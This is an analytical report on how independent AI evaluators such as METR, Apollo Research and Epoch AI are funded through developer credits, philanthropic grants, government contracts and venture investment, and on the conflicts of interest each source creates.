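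Evaluators depend more on free credits when their tests use more tokens. Model use was only 11% of the software budget above, and an evaluator that lost its free credits could find that sum elsewhere. With runs of 100 million tokens, model use would be $115,600, or 51% of the total, and losing the credits might end the project. The distinction between accepting free tokens and accepting cash therefore matters less as tests get longer. METR openly describes its free tokens as "significant", but readers can't tell from that whether they are worth 1% of its budget or 30%. A dollar value at list prices would be more helpful.

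Credits leave an evaluator freer than cash does in one respect. They cannot pay salaries, so no one loses a job if a developer withdraws them. A donor can also replace credits for models already on sale. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. At the prices in the software budget, that would cover model use for 44 tests with short runs or five with long ones.

Donations can't replace access to an unreleased model, because developers don't sell that access. An evaluator that paid its own way would still need the developer's permission, and would still have a reason to stay on good terms. Transluce, for example, accepts no fee, but it hopes to carry out a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and the two have not settled the details. METR will choose its own priorities in its study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but only within the access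 and resources that OpenAI has agreed to.

The first public quarrel over the pilots was about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Apollo had made it a condition of the pilot that it could publicly explain the limits of its work, and it was willing to use that right while OpenAI was still deciding what Apollo's staff could see. One case can't show that dependence is harmless, particularly because an evaluator that keeps quiet to protect its access leaves no public trace.

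The main argument for free model use is that charging for it would exclude the poorest evaluators. METR could pay $115,600 to test a model without much difficulty, but a university group with $300,000 a year would have to spend more than a third of its budget. If every evaluator had to pay list price, only a few well-funded organisations could test models, and they would depend more heavily on the few donors able to support them.

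This is a good argument for giving evaluators credits, but not for letting each developer decide privately who gets them. A developer could publish a fixed allowance and give it to any group that met stated conditions, including its critics. It could also donate credits to a pool that someone else distributes. A small evaluator could then publish an unwelcome result about a released model without risking its credits, though it would still need an invitation to test the next model before release.

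## Who gives grants for evaluations, and on what terms?

The charities that test AI models rely mainly on grants, and the largest grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often estimates, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and these totalled about $35 million that year. Smaller sources include Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit, and Schmidt Sciences. The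 OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. These totals include academic research, training and policy work, so evaluators get only part of the money.

METR's first large grant came from outside this circle. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million. The Audacious Project is a group of donors based at TED, the conference nonprofit. Its members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott.

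The table lists some of the grants with public amounts. Information on the 2025 awards comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and the rest comes from the grant-makers' or recipients' own pages. Palisade Research is a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI agents.

| Evaluator | Grant-maker | Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
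| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | May 2024 | $2,178,700 | General support |
| METR | Audacious Project | October 2024 | About $17 million | Testing autonomous agents |
| METR | SFF | 2025 | $548,000 | General support, $428,000 of it conditional |
| FAR.AI | SFF | 2025 | $919,000 | General support, $719,000 of it conditional |
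| Palisade Research | SFF | 2025 | $1,133,000 | General support, $928,000 of it conditional |
| SecureBio | SFF | 2025 | $754,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Coefficient also gave Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

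Evaluators differ in how much they disclose about their donors. Epoch AI lists $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022 and a total of about $2.2 million from the other large donors whose amounts it discloses. METR names many of its supporters, including Longview's pooled funds, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but doesn't say how much each gave. Outsiders therefore can't tell which donor METR depends on most.

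### How a grant works

A grant-maker can publish a call for proposals, wait for applications or look for people to fund. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy called for proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and it awarded $25 million before closing the call in July 2024, according to Coefficient Giving. The British and American AI institutes later used two of these benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

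Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy issued another call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. The full terms are in Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests of whether AI agents could automate AI research, master unfamiliar competitive environments, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. It would consider tests of other abilities if the applicant could explain how those abilities might lead to a global catastrophe. The tasks would probably need to take leading experts days, and a high score had to be convincing evidence that a model could do serious harm. The call also covered the science of evaluation and ways for outsiders to test models without endangering the developer's security.

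Applicants began with an expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy thought should take no more than an hour. Those it invited to continue wrote a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours. A staff member then investigated the proposal and worked out the final budget with the applicant. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within three weeks at each written stage, but it gave no feedback to most applicants it rejected at the first stage.

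First grants tend to be short. For a related programme on AI policy, *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. (RFP stands for "request for proposals".)

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a June 2023 grant to Apollo, a new organisation that planned to study whether models were deceptive. Eleven months later, Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant for general support, which Apollo could spend on salaries, rent or whatever research it thought most useful. Apollo also won a grant from the developers' AI Safety Fund, restricted to building monitors that look for scheming without access to a model's inner workings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over $5 million for 11 projects, an average of roughly half a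 million dollars each.

General support is especially useful to an evaluator because it pays for things nobody commissions, such as an accountant or a month spent investigating an odd result. Epoch AI can use its $22.7 million from October 2026 this way, but not the $2.74 million that Coefficient gave it in March for a public tracker of data centres.

METR's Audacious money has the broad purpose of developing tests of how well AI systems act as autonomous agents and helping companies and governments run them, while RAND's work concentrates on misuse. The purpose of METR's money covers most of what it was doing in 2024, but fits less obviously with its newer research into whether models would choose to misbehave, so METR may need other money for that. METR's total income in 2024 was $13.6 million, less than its share of the award, so it can't have recorded the whole share that year. The rest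 was probably due later or depended on conditions.

Funders usually decide afresh whether to renew a grant. Epoch AI received $4,132,488 in April 2024, which Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* describes as a two-year grant. Coefficient gave it another $8.5 million only a year later. An evaluator that can count on early renewal can hold less money in reserve and hire before its funds run low.

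METR reports to its donors every few months. It told them in its report for December 2025 to February 2026 that its method for measuring how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable. In the next report, in June, METR partly credited donors for its recent hiring. Both reports have a section on press coverage, which shows how much attention METR's work gets but not whether the work is right.

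In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 12 recommenders estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation that applied. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender, software turned the estimates into grants, and he could then adjust the amounts. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. For example, SecureBio's whole award came from recommenders on the main track, and those on the two specialised tracks recommended nothing for it.

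Many applicants chose to take part of their award as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if they raise money elsewhere. METR received $120,000 early and could claim the other $428,000 only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of September 2026. FAR.AI chose to receive 25 cents for each dollar it raised elsewhere, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. These pledges encourage evaluators to find more donors, but a group that can't attract other donors gets little from them.

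### What a grant-maker can influence

A grant-maker can decide which evaluators exist even if it never sees a draft report. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Apollo might have found other start-up money in 2023, but few donors were interested in testing models for deception at the time.

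Existing evaluators also have reason to worry about their funder's opinion. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that one programme officer's decision can "virtually dictate the grantee's survival", and describes strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is one person's experience, but the staffing figures make it plausible. If Coefficient gives away $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 with a staff of 70, as the bulletin estimates, that is about $14 million per person.

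Evaluators can also learn from a call for proposals which questions will attract money. A group that wanted to test whether chatbots harm children's mental health would have struggled to qualify for the 2025 benchmark money, which was for AI agents and global catastrophes. Transluce included mental health and child safety in an appeal on Manifund, a public fundraising site. It wanted $11 million for the year, $2 million of it through Manifund, and planned to spend about 15% ($1.65 million if it reached its target) on testing new models and studying urgent public concerns. An evaluator with many small donors can choose its subjects more freely, though raising the money takes longer.

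Grantees also influence funders. Open Philanthropy thanked Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, among others, for comments on drafts of the 2025 call. Consulting people who know the subject improves the call, but it also gives existing grantees a say in what newcomers can get money for.

Some Coefficient staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they have also shifted towards recruiting people to fill gaps in the field, including a need for more specialised auditors. They closed a call for proposals to make time for this. Recruiting may be the quickest way to start a badly needed evaluator, but an outsider with an unfamiliar idea is less likely to be noticed. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for open applications because they bring in projects nobody would have thought to ask for.

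Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It also reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source. For those grantees, each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more.

### Do donors, developers and evaluators share money and people?

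In September 2026, Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its supporters think AI could destroy humanity. Coefficient's founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to the movement.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, wrote a letter asking developers to use embedded evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Responding in November 2026 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, those charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

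Four of the grant-makers described above have money from people or organisations that invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, though how much of their stakes most of those investors still hold is unclear. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor. The others included Moskovitz; the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now Macroscopic Ventures. Fortune (2025) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also put $500 million into Anthropic while FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was backing efforts to reduce the risks of AI.

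Apollo, Epoch AI and Redwood have a close financial link to an Anthropic investor through Coefficient, because Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of its grants. METR's link looks weaker. Its published list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient or Good Ventures, though it ends with "many others". The list does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 2025 award was at most $548,000, or about 7% of what METR spent in 2024. Bak-Coleman's description of charities setting up evaluators also fits Apollo better than METR, since METR began as a project inside another research nonprofit.

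People link funders and evaluators at least as much as money does. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed Longview's AI programme. Ajeya Cotra was at Open Philanthropy when it drafted the 2025 call for evaluations and is now on METR's technical staff. Critics are connected too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who questioned Goodfire's place in OpenAI's pilots, was one of the recommenders on a specialised track that suggested $265,000 of METR's award from Tallinn. These connections suggest that the people who pay for evaluations and the people who carry them out often share assumptions about AI, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

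The most personal example in Curi's article is that one of the lead outside investigators in the Hugging Face investigation is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer if nobody had discussed the board seat with him before it ended. METR or OpenAI could strengthen it by saying when those discussions began.

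These criticisms point to opposite biases. A donor who believes AI may kill everyone might prefer alarming results, while a donor with shares in Anthropic would lose money if an alarming result hurt the company. One person can have both motives, as Moskovitz and Tallinn might. The motives need not cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient toward one company.

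### Do charitable vehicles and disclosure solve the problem?

Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, transferred a $500 million stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). If they can't take the money back, they no longer get richer when Anthropic's shares rise.

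But the transfer still leaves evaluators exposed to Anthropic's share price. If the vehicle's returns pay for future grants, a 20% fall in the value of a $500 million stake would leave $100 million less for charity, nearly three times Redwood's grant. A programme officer would have no personal reason to protect Anthropic, but might still notice that the company's success pays for the work. Selling the shares and buying a broad index fund would weaken that tie much more than changing who owns the shares.

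Bak-Coleman responds to the charitable-vehicle argument by saying that the structure and its public appearance matter more than anyone's intentions. He applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. METR wrote the test for staff working on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to donors. That seems fair, because a reader could care about both. METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the remaining ones in its reports on companies. To apply the test to donors, readers would also need to know how much the donors gave and any large holdings those donors have in the companies METR assesses.

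Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could create conflicts, including relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers may recommend a second reviewer or remove the investigator from the decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards. These are sensible precautions against an investigator favouring a friend, but the disclosures go to managers and lawyers, so the public has to trust that they work. The limits on staff trading also leave open which investments the donors should hold.

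The other common reply is that the field is small. That is a good reason for an evaluator to hire people from Anthropic, since few others know how such models are built, but it is a weaker defence of the financial links. Many foundations have no stake in an AI developer, and the Audacious Project shows that a large grant for evaluations can come from donors outside the field.

### New money from developers' staff

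Anthropic's staff may soon become much larger donors than Moskovitz and Tuna. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be worth roughly $38 billion at that valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That is more than five times the $7 billion that Coefficient and its predecessors have given to all causes so far. (The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.)

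Smith quotes a larger estimate from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated that planned share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and 1% of the spending went to evaluators, they would receive $370 million a year, about 45 times METR's spending in 2024. Donors may give less than this, because share prices could fall, the pledges may not be enforceable, and newly rich people often take years to start giving.

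Transformer expects evaluators to do well if the money comes, because their work helps a company such as Anthropic show that it is responsible. It expects little of it to reach groups that want to stop AI development. Employees could sincerely believe in evaluations and still be reluctant to fund work that might put their own company out of business.

Anthropic has already run into this conflict. Its safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to act as reviewers. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's ban on employees' gifts covers direct donations, but some of the other nonprofits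 that might benefit had no published rule when Transformer checked.

Pooled funds are harder to deal with because the grant-maker chooses who receives the money. Coefficient now invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, including AI safety. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Anthropic's executives favour it, and it is likely to be one of the main channels for their money. An Anthropic employee's money could reach METR through a pool like Longview's without the employee directing it there, and METR's ban wouldn't clearly prevent that. METR could ask the pools to keep Anthropic employees' money out of its grants, or it could refuse the grants altogether, though an evaluator with fewer donors might not be able to afford to refuse.

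## What do governments buy from outside evaluators?

Governments are an alternative to funding from developers and their staff, and they don't lose money when an alarming report lowers an AI company's share price. But they mostly buy parts of tests and seldom ask an outsider to judge a model. AISI, the British institute, pays outsiders to write tasks, work out how attackers might behave and recruit people for experiments. Its own staff then test new models. In *AISI ChemBio*, for example, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asks for a supplier to expand a set of automated chemistry and biology tests and support the institute's studies with human participants. An evaluator can profit from such a contract and still have nothing to publish.

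### Five ways to pay

In a tender, a public body publishes a description of what it wants, and officials score the bids against announced criteria. Large tenders often come in lots, which are separate contracts that different bidders can win.

A framework contract settles the general terms in advance, so that a department can place orders later without renegotiating them. AISI buys much of its outside work through a looser version called a dynamic purchasing system, which suppliers can join while it is running. GCA, the British government's purchasing agency, runs the one for AI. Joining doesn't guarantee a supplier any work, because departments invite the suppliers in the system to compete for each order.

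A direct award goes to one supplier without competition, and officials must justify it. In DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), the justification is that only Trail of Bits, a security company, could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". DSIT used the same sentence for two other awards in early 2024, changing only the supplier's name. The reason was believable at the time because very few organisations had built tests of this kind. But a rival that thinks it could have done the work has nothing specific to dispute.

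Under all three arrangements the government is a customer, and it usually owns what it pays for. In 2024 AISI ordered tests of hacking ability on the government's standard terms, which the Crown Prosecution Service's *Order Form* (2024) reproduces for an unrelated AI contract. Under these terms, the buyer owns any new intellectual property, and the supplier may use it only to carry out the contract while it lasts. An evaluator would therefore need the government's permission to publish a test it built under the contract or sell it to anyone else. The evaluator keeps ownership of tests it had already built, but the government gets a permanent, free licence to use and change them.

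These terms are negotiable. The AI purchasing system has its own terms on intellectual property, and the UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025) offers several options, including buyer ownership and release under an open licence. An evaluator that gives up ownership should at least charge for it. In the software budget above, the evaluator spread one-off costs of $668,900 over ten models. If a government owned that test, the evaluator could not count on using it again, and the contract would have to cover the whole sum.

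With a research grant, the government funds a project that the researchers have proposed. They normally keep the results and can publish them, though the agreement may require them to notify the funder first. AISI's Challenge Fund gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, and supports new evaluations among other work. Even the largest grant would cover well under half of the one-off costs in the software budget. It would go further in a university group whose staff already have salaries.

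A prize or bounty pays for finished work that meets published conditions, and its rules determine who owns the work. AISI came close to this in October 2024, when it hired a company called Smarter Society to run a fund for buying outside evaluations. AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number it had, according to DSIT's 2025 award notice. The contract was worth £2.3 million for just over five months. Most of that was presumably for the people who wrote the tests, since administration alone would hardly cost so much. If a fund pays only for finished tests, the writers of rejected ones get nothing, and a small evaluator can't afford many rejections.

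### What AISI has bought

DSIT publishes notices of many contracts it awards for AISI. The table lists the main awards for evaluation and closely related work from September 2023 to October 2025.

| Supplier | Date | Work | Value | How DSIT chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | January 2024 | Cyber evaluation and advice | £293,151 | Direct award |
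| FutureHouse | January 2024 | Biology evaluations | £235,084 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | February 2024 | Sets of tasks for testing AI | £155,012 | Direct award |
| Deloitte | July 2024 | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Four bids |
| Smarter Society | October 2024 | Running the evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | Purchasing system |
| Faculty | November 2024 | Study of attacks on safeguards | £298,630 | Tender |
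| Rethink Priorities | December 2024 | Private cyber tests | £545,000 | Purchasing system |
| Capgemini | December 2024 | "Strategic Business Partner" | £1,875,000 | Purchasing system |
| Rethink Priorities UK | July 2025 | Cyber and autonomy research and tests | £5,000,000 | 18 bids |
| SaferAI | October 2025 | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct award |

These awards total about £11.6 million, and roughly half went to Rethink Priorities and its British arm. Rethink Priorities is a research nonprofit that was also Apollo's fiscal sponsor.

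In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that AISI had contracted it to develop evaluations of whether models can deceive people. By then, Apollo had signed only two commercial contracts and had received money from seven philanthropic sources. It did not disclose what AISI paid. The most likely match in the public record is a £155,012 award to Rethink Priorities, published in DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024). Apollo Research's launch announcement says that Apollo began as a project sponsored by Rethink Priorities, and a sponsor usually signs its projects' contracts. However, the notice mentions neither Apollo nor deception, so this is a guess. If it is right, AISI's commission was worth about a tenth of the $2.2 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Apollo in May 2024, and it would have helped Apollo's reputation more than its budget.

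The supplier that DSIT pays may not write the tests itself. For the private cyber tests of December 2024, DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) lists Crystal Peak as Rethink Priorities' key subcontractor. AISI hired Capgemini, a large consultancy, as part of an effort to contract "a series of partners" to develop evaluations, according to DSIT's 2025 notice. Capgemini's contract ran from 19 December 2024 to 31 March 2025, and its published total works out at about £18,000 a day. Some of that money may have gone to specialist evaluators, but the total doesn't show how much.

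The early awards were small and short. Pattern Labs had a contract of less than three months, initially priced at £195,434. The price later rose by exactly half, according to DSIT's 2024 notice, which was the most that British procurement rules then allowed for many contract changes without a new competition. By 2025 AISI was making much larger commitments. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) values the Rethink Priorities UK contract at £5 million, twice the initial estimate.

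AISI also paid SaferAI, a French nonprofit, £63,543 to review AISI's own risk assessment methods, according to DSIT's notice of October 2025. The sum is smaller than the others, but few developers have hired outsiders to examine how they assess risk.

Assembling this list from official records takes patience. DSIT's notice for FutureHouse is titled "235084", which is the price in pounds, and the SaferAI notice is titled "Justification". DSIT published the Smarter Society award almost a year after making it. Still, these records contain more prices than all the frontier developers together have published about their evaluators.

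### The European tender

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. It put out a tender for technical assistance worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes six lots. Five of them each cover one kind of risk:

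- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, meaning broader harms to society

The sixth lot is for software and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents. Separate lots let an evaluator with one speciality bid for just one, but they also mean that the Commission decides in advance how much money goes to each risk.

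Contractors on the five risk lots do similar work. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. They then build new evaluations, fit existing public ones into the same framework and write a standard procedure for assessing models. They also brief officials regularly on new models and techniques. On request, they do red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous.

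A LessWrong post, *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, lists the cyberattacks lot at €2 million, the CBRN and loss of control lots at €1.8 million each, and the manipulation lot at €1.2 million. That leaves €2.28 million of the €9.08 million for the other two lots. The post mainly argues that AI safety organisations are missing out on European contracts that would suit them.

Some of them did bid. FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for engineering. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose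 AI, won the work on sociotechnical risks.

The CBRN work pays six organisations €1.8 million over three years, an average of €100,000 each per year. FAR.AI presumably gets more than that and the subcontractors less, but none of them could support a large team on it. The laboratory trial in the biology budget above would cost around $2 million, so one uplift study of that size could use up the entire €1.8 million. The AI Office will have to settle for smaller studies or find more money.

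METR says its contract is to support the AI Office's "approach and technical methods for assessing loss of control risks". This closely matches the third lot, though METR does not identify the tender. Even if METR received the full value of the lot, spread over three years, the annual income would be less than a tenth of what it spent in 2024, which is consistent with METR calling the contract a small part of its income. Since METR refuses fees from developers, a contract like this is one of the few ways it can earn money from its expertise.

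The notice describes the new evaluation tools as "private to the Commission", and the Commission's standard service contracts normally give the EU ownership of the results. METR and FAR.AI can still publish their other research, but they will probably need permission to publish the tests they build for the AI Office.

### Paid and unpaid work for the US institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has paid at least one small evaluator, SecureBio. SecureBio (2026) describes the European work as its second major government contract for evaluating biological threats, after an award from CAISI, but does not give the price of either.

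CAISI also works with outsiders without paying them. METR and Apollo joined a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CAISI is part of. Members sign cooperative research agreements, and under US law a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but not money. An evaluator may get useful contacts and some influence over official guidance, but it needs other money to pay anyone it sends to the meetings.

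Government interest does not necessarily lead to sales, either. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported "significantly increased US government interest" in Apollo's work and announced a Washington office to inform officials and help develop policy. Meanwhile, Apollo was building a commercial product to monitor coding agents, and evaluations had become the second priority of its research on scheming.

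### Are government contracts good for a small evaluator?

Government contracts appeal to evaluators mainly because the tested company does not control the income. If OpenAI stopped working with an evaluator, AISI could keep paying it. This protection is incomplete in Britain because AISI needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so it too has reason to stay on good terms with them. The AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act empowers it to evaluate general-purpose models and the Commission can restrict a model's availability. A finding by METR or FAR.AI could therefore have legal consequences through the AI Office that it would not have if it were only published in a blog post.

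Government money arrives slowly, mainly because contracts take a long time to agree. The government's standard terms require payment within 30 days of a valid invoice, although a department can withhold payment for incomplete work. But bids for AISI's private cyber tests closed on 22 August 2024, the work was due to start on 3 December, and the contract was signed on 12 December. Four people at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for Zero Energy would cost about $230,000 over the three and a half months between the bid deadline and the planned start. An evaluator with other projects could keep them busy, but a new one might have to turn the contract down. The European tender took even longer. The Commission wrote its notice before August 2025, and FAR.AI and SecureBio announced their win in February 2026.

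Direct awards are much quicker. Pattern Labs started work 17 days after DSIT awarded its contract. But direct awards favour organisations that officials already know.

Eligibility rules seem less of an obstacle than small organisations might fear, at least in Britain. DSIT's usual terms for the cyber tests required £5 million of employers' liability insurance, but it accepted $2 million from Rethink Priorities. It also dropped a set of clauses on suppliers in financial difficulty and a requirement for a financial guarantee. Small or medium-sized firms made 13 of the 18 bids for the £5 million contract in 2025, and one of them won. Quality counted for 70% of the marks and price for only 20%, which helps specialists. Consultancies have still won some of the work. Deloitte beat three other bidders for the work on chemistry and biology benchmarks, in a competition where DSIT's *AI Safety Institute*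 (2024) lists price as the only criterion.

Bidding also takes time, and 17 of those 18 bidders got nothing for it. Apollo complained in its 2024 review that raising money had taken its leaders away from research, and writing bids would probably have the same effect. Joining a consortium or working under a larger contractor reduces the paperwork, but the lead organisation then negotiates with the government and may take a share of the money.

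Secrecy is harder to assess because it is partly a technical necessity. A leaked test is of little use, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has good reason to keep its cyber tests private. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute's purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and a secret test can help do that. The test is much less useful to the evaluator, which can't show it to a donor or another customer, and outside researchers can't check its quality. The institute could compromise by keeping the questions secret but publishing the method and a few examples it no longer uses.

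Governments can also keep prices secret. In its *Order Form* (2025) for a RAND Europe study of AI in critical infrastructure, DSIT blacked out the estimated charges and agreed to treat the technical bid as confidential. If it did the same for evaluations, small evaluators would find it harder to work out what to charge.

The annual budget has so far caused more visible trouble than changes of government. Britain's governing party changed in July 2024, and the body that is now AISI has had four names since 2023 (the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute). It kept buying evaluations throughout, and made its largest known award a year after the election. But Smarter Society's and Capgemini's contracts both ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the financial year, as did Faculty's, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys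 Partner* (2024). DSIT had not confirmed its budget for the following year when it ordered the private cyber tests, so it added a clause that let either side leave on 31 March with a month's notice. Its later award notice gives an end date of 30 September 2025, so apparently neither side used the clause. Even so, Rethink Priorities could not have safely offered anyone a year's employment based on that order.

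The standard terms also allow a department to cancel an order on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Unless it has negotiated better terms, an evaluator with a £5 million contract can therefore count on only about three months' work.

In the long run, the institutes' own staff may be the evaluators' strongest competition. AISI calls itself the "world's largest and best-funded team" for understanding advanced AI risks in its job advert *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission expects about 40 openings for contract staff in 2027, if the budget allows. The institutes recruit from the same small group of people as the evaluators. Because a government usually owns the tests it buys, its staff can run them on the next model without hiring the evaluator again.

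AISI still buys outside help. It needed SpecterOps to help build its hardest cyber range, and because tests go out of date quickly, it will probably need help with the next one too. An evaluator that keeps developing harder tests can expect more government work than one that only runs old ones.

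## Why do investors back AI testing companies?

Investors back AI testing companies mainly because they expect ordinary businesses to need the skills that frontier developers pay for today. An investor, unlike a donor, needs the company's shares to become worth much more.

### What investors need

Most startups fail, so a venture fund depends on a few large successes. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and hopes to triple its money. If six fail and three return only what the fund put in, the tenth has to return $270 million, or 27 times the investment. The fund must also pay its own backers in cash, usually within about ten years. By then the successful company has to find a buyer or list on a stock exchange. An evaluator that made a steady profit of $2 million a year could do excellent work and still disappoint its investors.

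There are too few frontier developers to support that growth. Suppose investors value a testing company at $450 million, hope to sell it for ten times as much, and expect a buyer to pay ten times its annual revenue. The company would then need $450 million in revenue a year. Six developers would have to pay it $75 million each, or it would have to sell about 3,600 tests a year at the average cost of $123,690 in the software budget above. It could earn the same by selling $100,000 software subscriptions to 4,500 ordinary businesses, which is difficult but possible.

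### From testing models to selling software

Gray Swan has gone further along this route than most evaluators. In May 2026 it announced a $40 million investment co-led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that the company had more than 20 customers at the time, including developers and other large businesses.

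Gray Swan collects attacks through its Arena platform, where people compete for prizes by trying to make AI models misbehave. It uses records of these attacks, more than a million so far, to train two products. Shade is an AI agent that attacks a customer's AI systems to find their weaknesses, and Cygnal monitors those systems in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. A business can pay for monitoring every month, while a developer needs a new test mainly when it has a new model.

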